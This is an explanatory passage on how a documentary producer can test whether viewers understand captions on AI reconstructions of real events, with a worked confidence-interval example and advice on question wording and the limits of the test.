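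Wording explains another part. "Flagged as a deepfake" implies deceit, while "AI-generated" describes a method and "manipulated" falls in between. Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT, so some of their effect may reflect readers' opinions of that product. Readers may also like a detailed notice without trusting the content more. LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) had 15 viewers examine posts about the US-Iran conflict with notes on which parts of an image AI had made and why. They used the notes, but liking a disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust what the post showed. That is arguably the right response, since a picture can be false even when its disclosure is honest.

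The timing of the warning also matters. Clark and Lewandowsky warned people before the video, while Wang and colleagues put the label at the end of the article, after readers had formed an impression. Late warnings can still help. An analysis of 25 studies on eyewitness memory found that warnings given after the misinformation cut its effect to less than half on average. Those participants, however, usually received an explicit warning in a quiet setting, which is very different from seeing a line in the end credits. The delay before the questions matters too. Most of the AI experiments measured belief within minutes, whereas Butler and colleagues waited a week.

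Researchers also measured different outcomes. Wang and colleagues found that labels affected participants' answers about accuracy but found no effect on their support for the policy. When a platform or broadcaster announces that its labels are effective, the claim may hold only for the outcome it measured.

### A test that a producer can run

None of these experiments showed viewers a labeled AI reconstruction of a real event in a documentary and asked them whether a recording of the event existed. A producer who wants to know what viewers of a particular film believe has to ask them. The test below compares two captions for the robbery scene, "AI-generated" and "AI reconstruction. Nobody filmed the robbery."

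1. Choose the scene that viewers are most likely to mistake for footage, and include a minute of the film on either side of it.
2. Recruit 400 people who resemble the intended audience and have not seen the film. Have a computer assign each of them at random to one of two versions, which differ only in the caption.
3. Ask them to watch the clip on the device they would normally use, without mentioning AI or labels.
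4. Ask them to describe what they saw. Then ask whether a recording of the robbery itself exists, with the options "yes", "no" and "can't tell". Leave questions about the caption until last, because they alert people to it.
5. Decide in advance which answers count as correct.

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, attention and knowledge of AI, so the caption is the only systematic difference between them. The European Commission expects deployers to consider elderly viewers and people who know little about AI, so the 400 participants should include both.

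Suppose 200 people see the longer caption and 140 of them correctly answer that no recording exists, while 200 others see "AI-generated" and 100 of them answer correctly. That is 70% against 50%, a difference of 20 percentage points. Another 400 people would give slightly different results, so the producer needs a range for the difference. The standard formula starts by multiplying each group's share of right answers by its share of wrong ones and dividing by the size of the group.

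- For the longer caption, 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200 = 0.00105.
- For "AI-generated", 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 200 = 0.00125.
- The square root of their sum, 0.0023, is about 0.048. This is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance.
- Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.094, or 9.4 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 11 to 29 points. If the producer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. Even a gain of about 11 points is worth five extra words, so the producer should use the longer caption.

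With only 50 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval would have run from about 1 to 39 points, too wide to show whether the longer caption helps a lot or hardly at all. Subgroup comparisons are imprecise for the same reason. If each group includes 40 people over 65, the margin of error for the difference between captions in that age group is about 21 points in either direction, so a 15-point difference could easily be due to chance.

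The wrong answers deserve as much attention as the right ones. Suppose 60 people misunderstood the longer caption, of whom 45 chose "can't tell" and 15 chose "yes". The 45 are unsure, which is a minor failure. The 15 believe a recording exists, and if they think they just watched it, they have made the mistake the caption was supposed to prevent. Their descriptions of the scene should show whether they think so.

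The "can't tell" option also keeps guesses out of the score. If the question offered only "yes" and "no", a group that understood nothing would get about 50% right by chance. A score of 70% could then mean that 40% of the group knew the answer and the other 60% guessed, half of them correctly.

### Choosing the question

The most common mistake in these tests is asking a question that participants interpret in different ways. Clark and Lewandowsky asked, "Do you think the video shows what actually happened?" They meant to ask whether someone had manipulated the video, but some participants answered about the slot machine noise, some pointed out that a confession describes a crime without showing it, and others judged whether Carter's account was accurate. The researchers discarded the results.

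The question is especially unsuitable for reconstructions, because an accurate reconstruction shows, in one sense, what actually happened. "Is this real?" has the same flaw. Questions about a camera, a date or a source, like those in the table of outcomes, are better.

As Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) explain in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, the answers won't reveal such a problem, because two people can read a question differently and choose the same answer. Researchers usually look for misreadings by asking a few people to think aloud as they answer, and a producer could do this in an afternoon with five or six colleagues from outside the production. Hazra and colleagues also built a tool that has language models answer draft questions in the role of varied participants, then checks their reasoning for conflicting interpretations. Twelve researchers who tried it found it useful. It can help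 a producer improve the wording, but simulated viewers can't replace the 400 real ones, since the tool's designers don't claim that the simulated answers match those of real people.

### What the test cannot show

The 70% is probably higher than the share of viewers who would understand the caption at home, because study participants watch a short clip knowing that questions will follow. Spearing and colleagues make the same point about their own five-second warning, since real labels are often subtle and may go unnoticed. The difference between the captions is more likely to apply at home than either percentage, but the better caption helps only viewers who notice it.

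The producer also can't tell from this result what viewers will remember. The producer can ask the same people the question about the gun again a week later, though some will probably not reply. Those who do may be the more attentive ones, so the second results will probably look too good. The follow-up is still worth doing, because a caption that works for an hour may leave people with a lasting false impression.

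The test doesn't measure whether the scene is fair to the people in it. Viewers might understand that nobody filmed the robbery and still think worse of the accused after watching someone with a realistic face commit it. Measuring that effect would take a third group who read Kerr's testimony and saw no pictures, like the control groups in the deepfake experiments. If the group that saw the scene judged the accused more harshly than the readers did, the pictures would account for the difference.

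Statistics can't determine whether 70% is enough. It may be tolerable for 30 in 100 viewers to misunderstand the disclosure on a street scene from the 1850s, but not on a scene in which a living person appears to commit a crime. The producer has to set the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise whatever number they get will tend to look acceptable.

The test also can't show that the caption is true. If a recording of the robbery turned up in an archive the team had never searched, the caption would have misled the 140 people who gave the "correct" answer.
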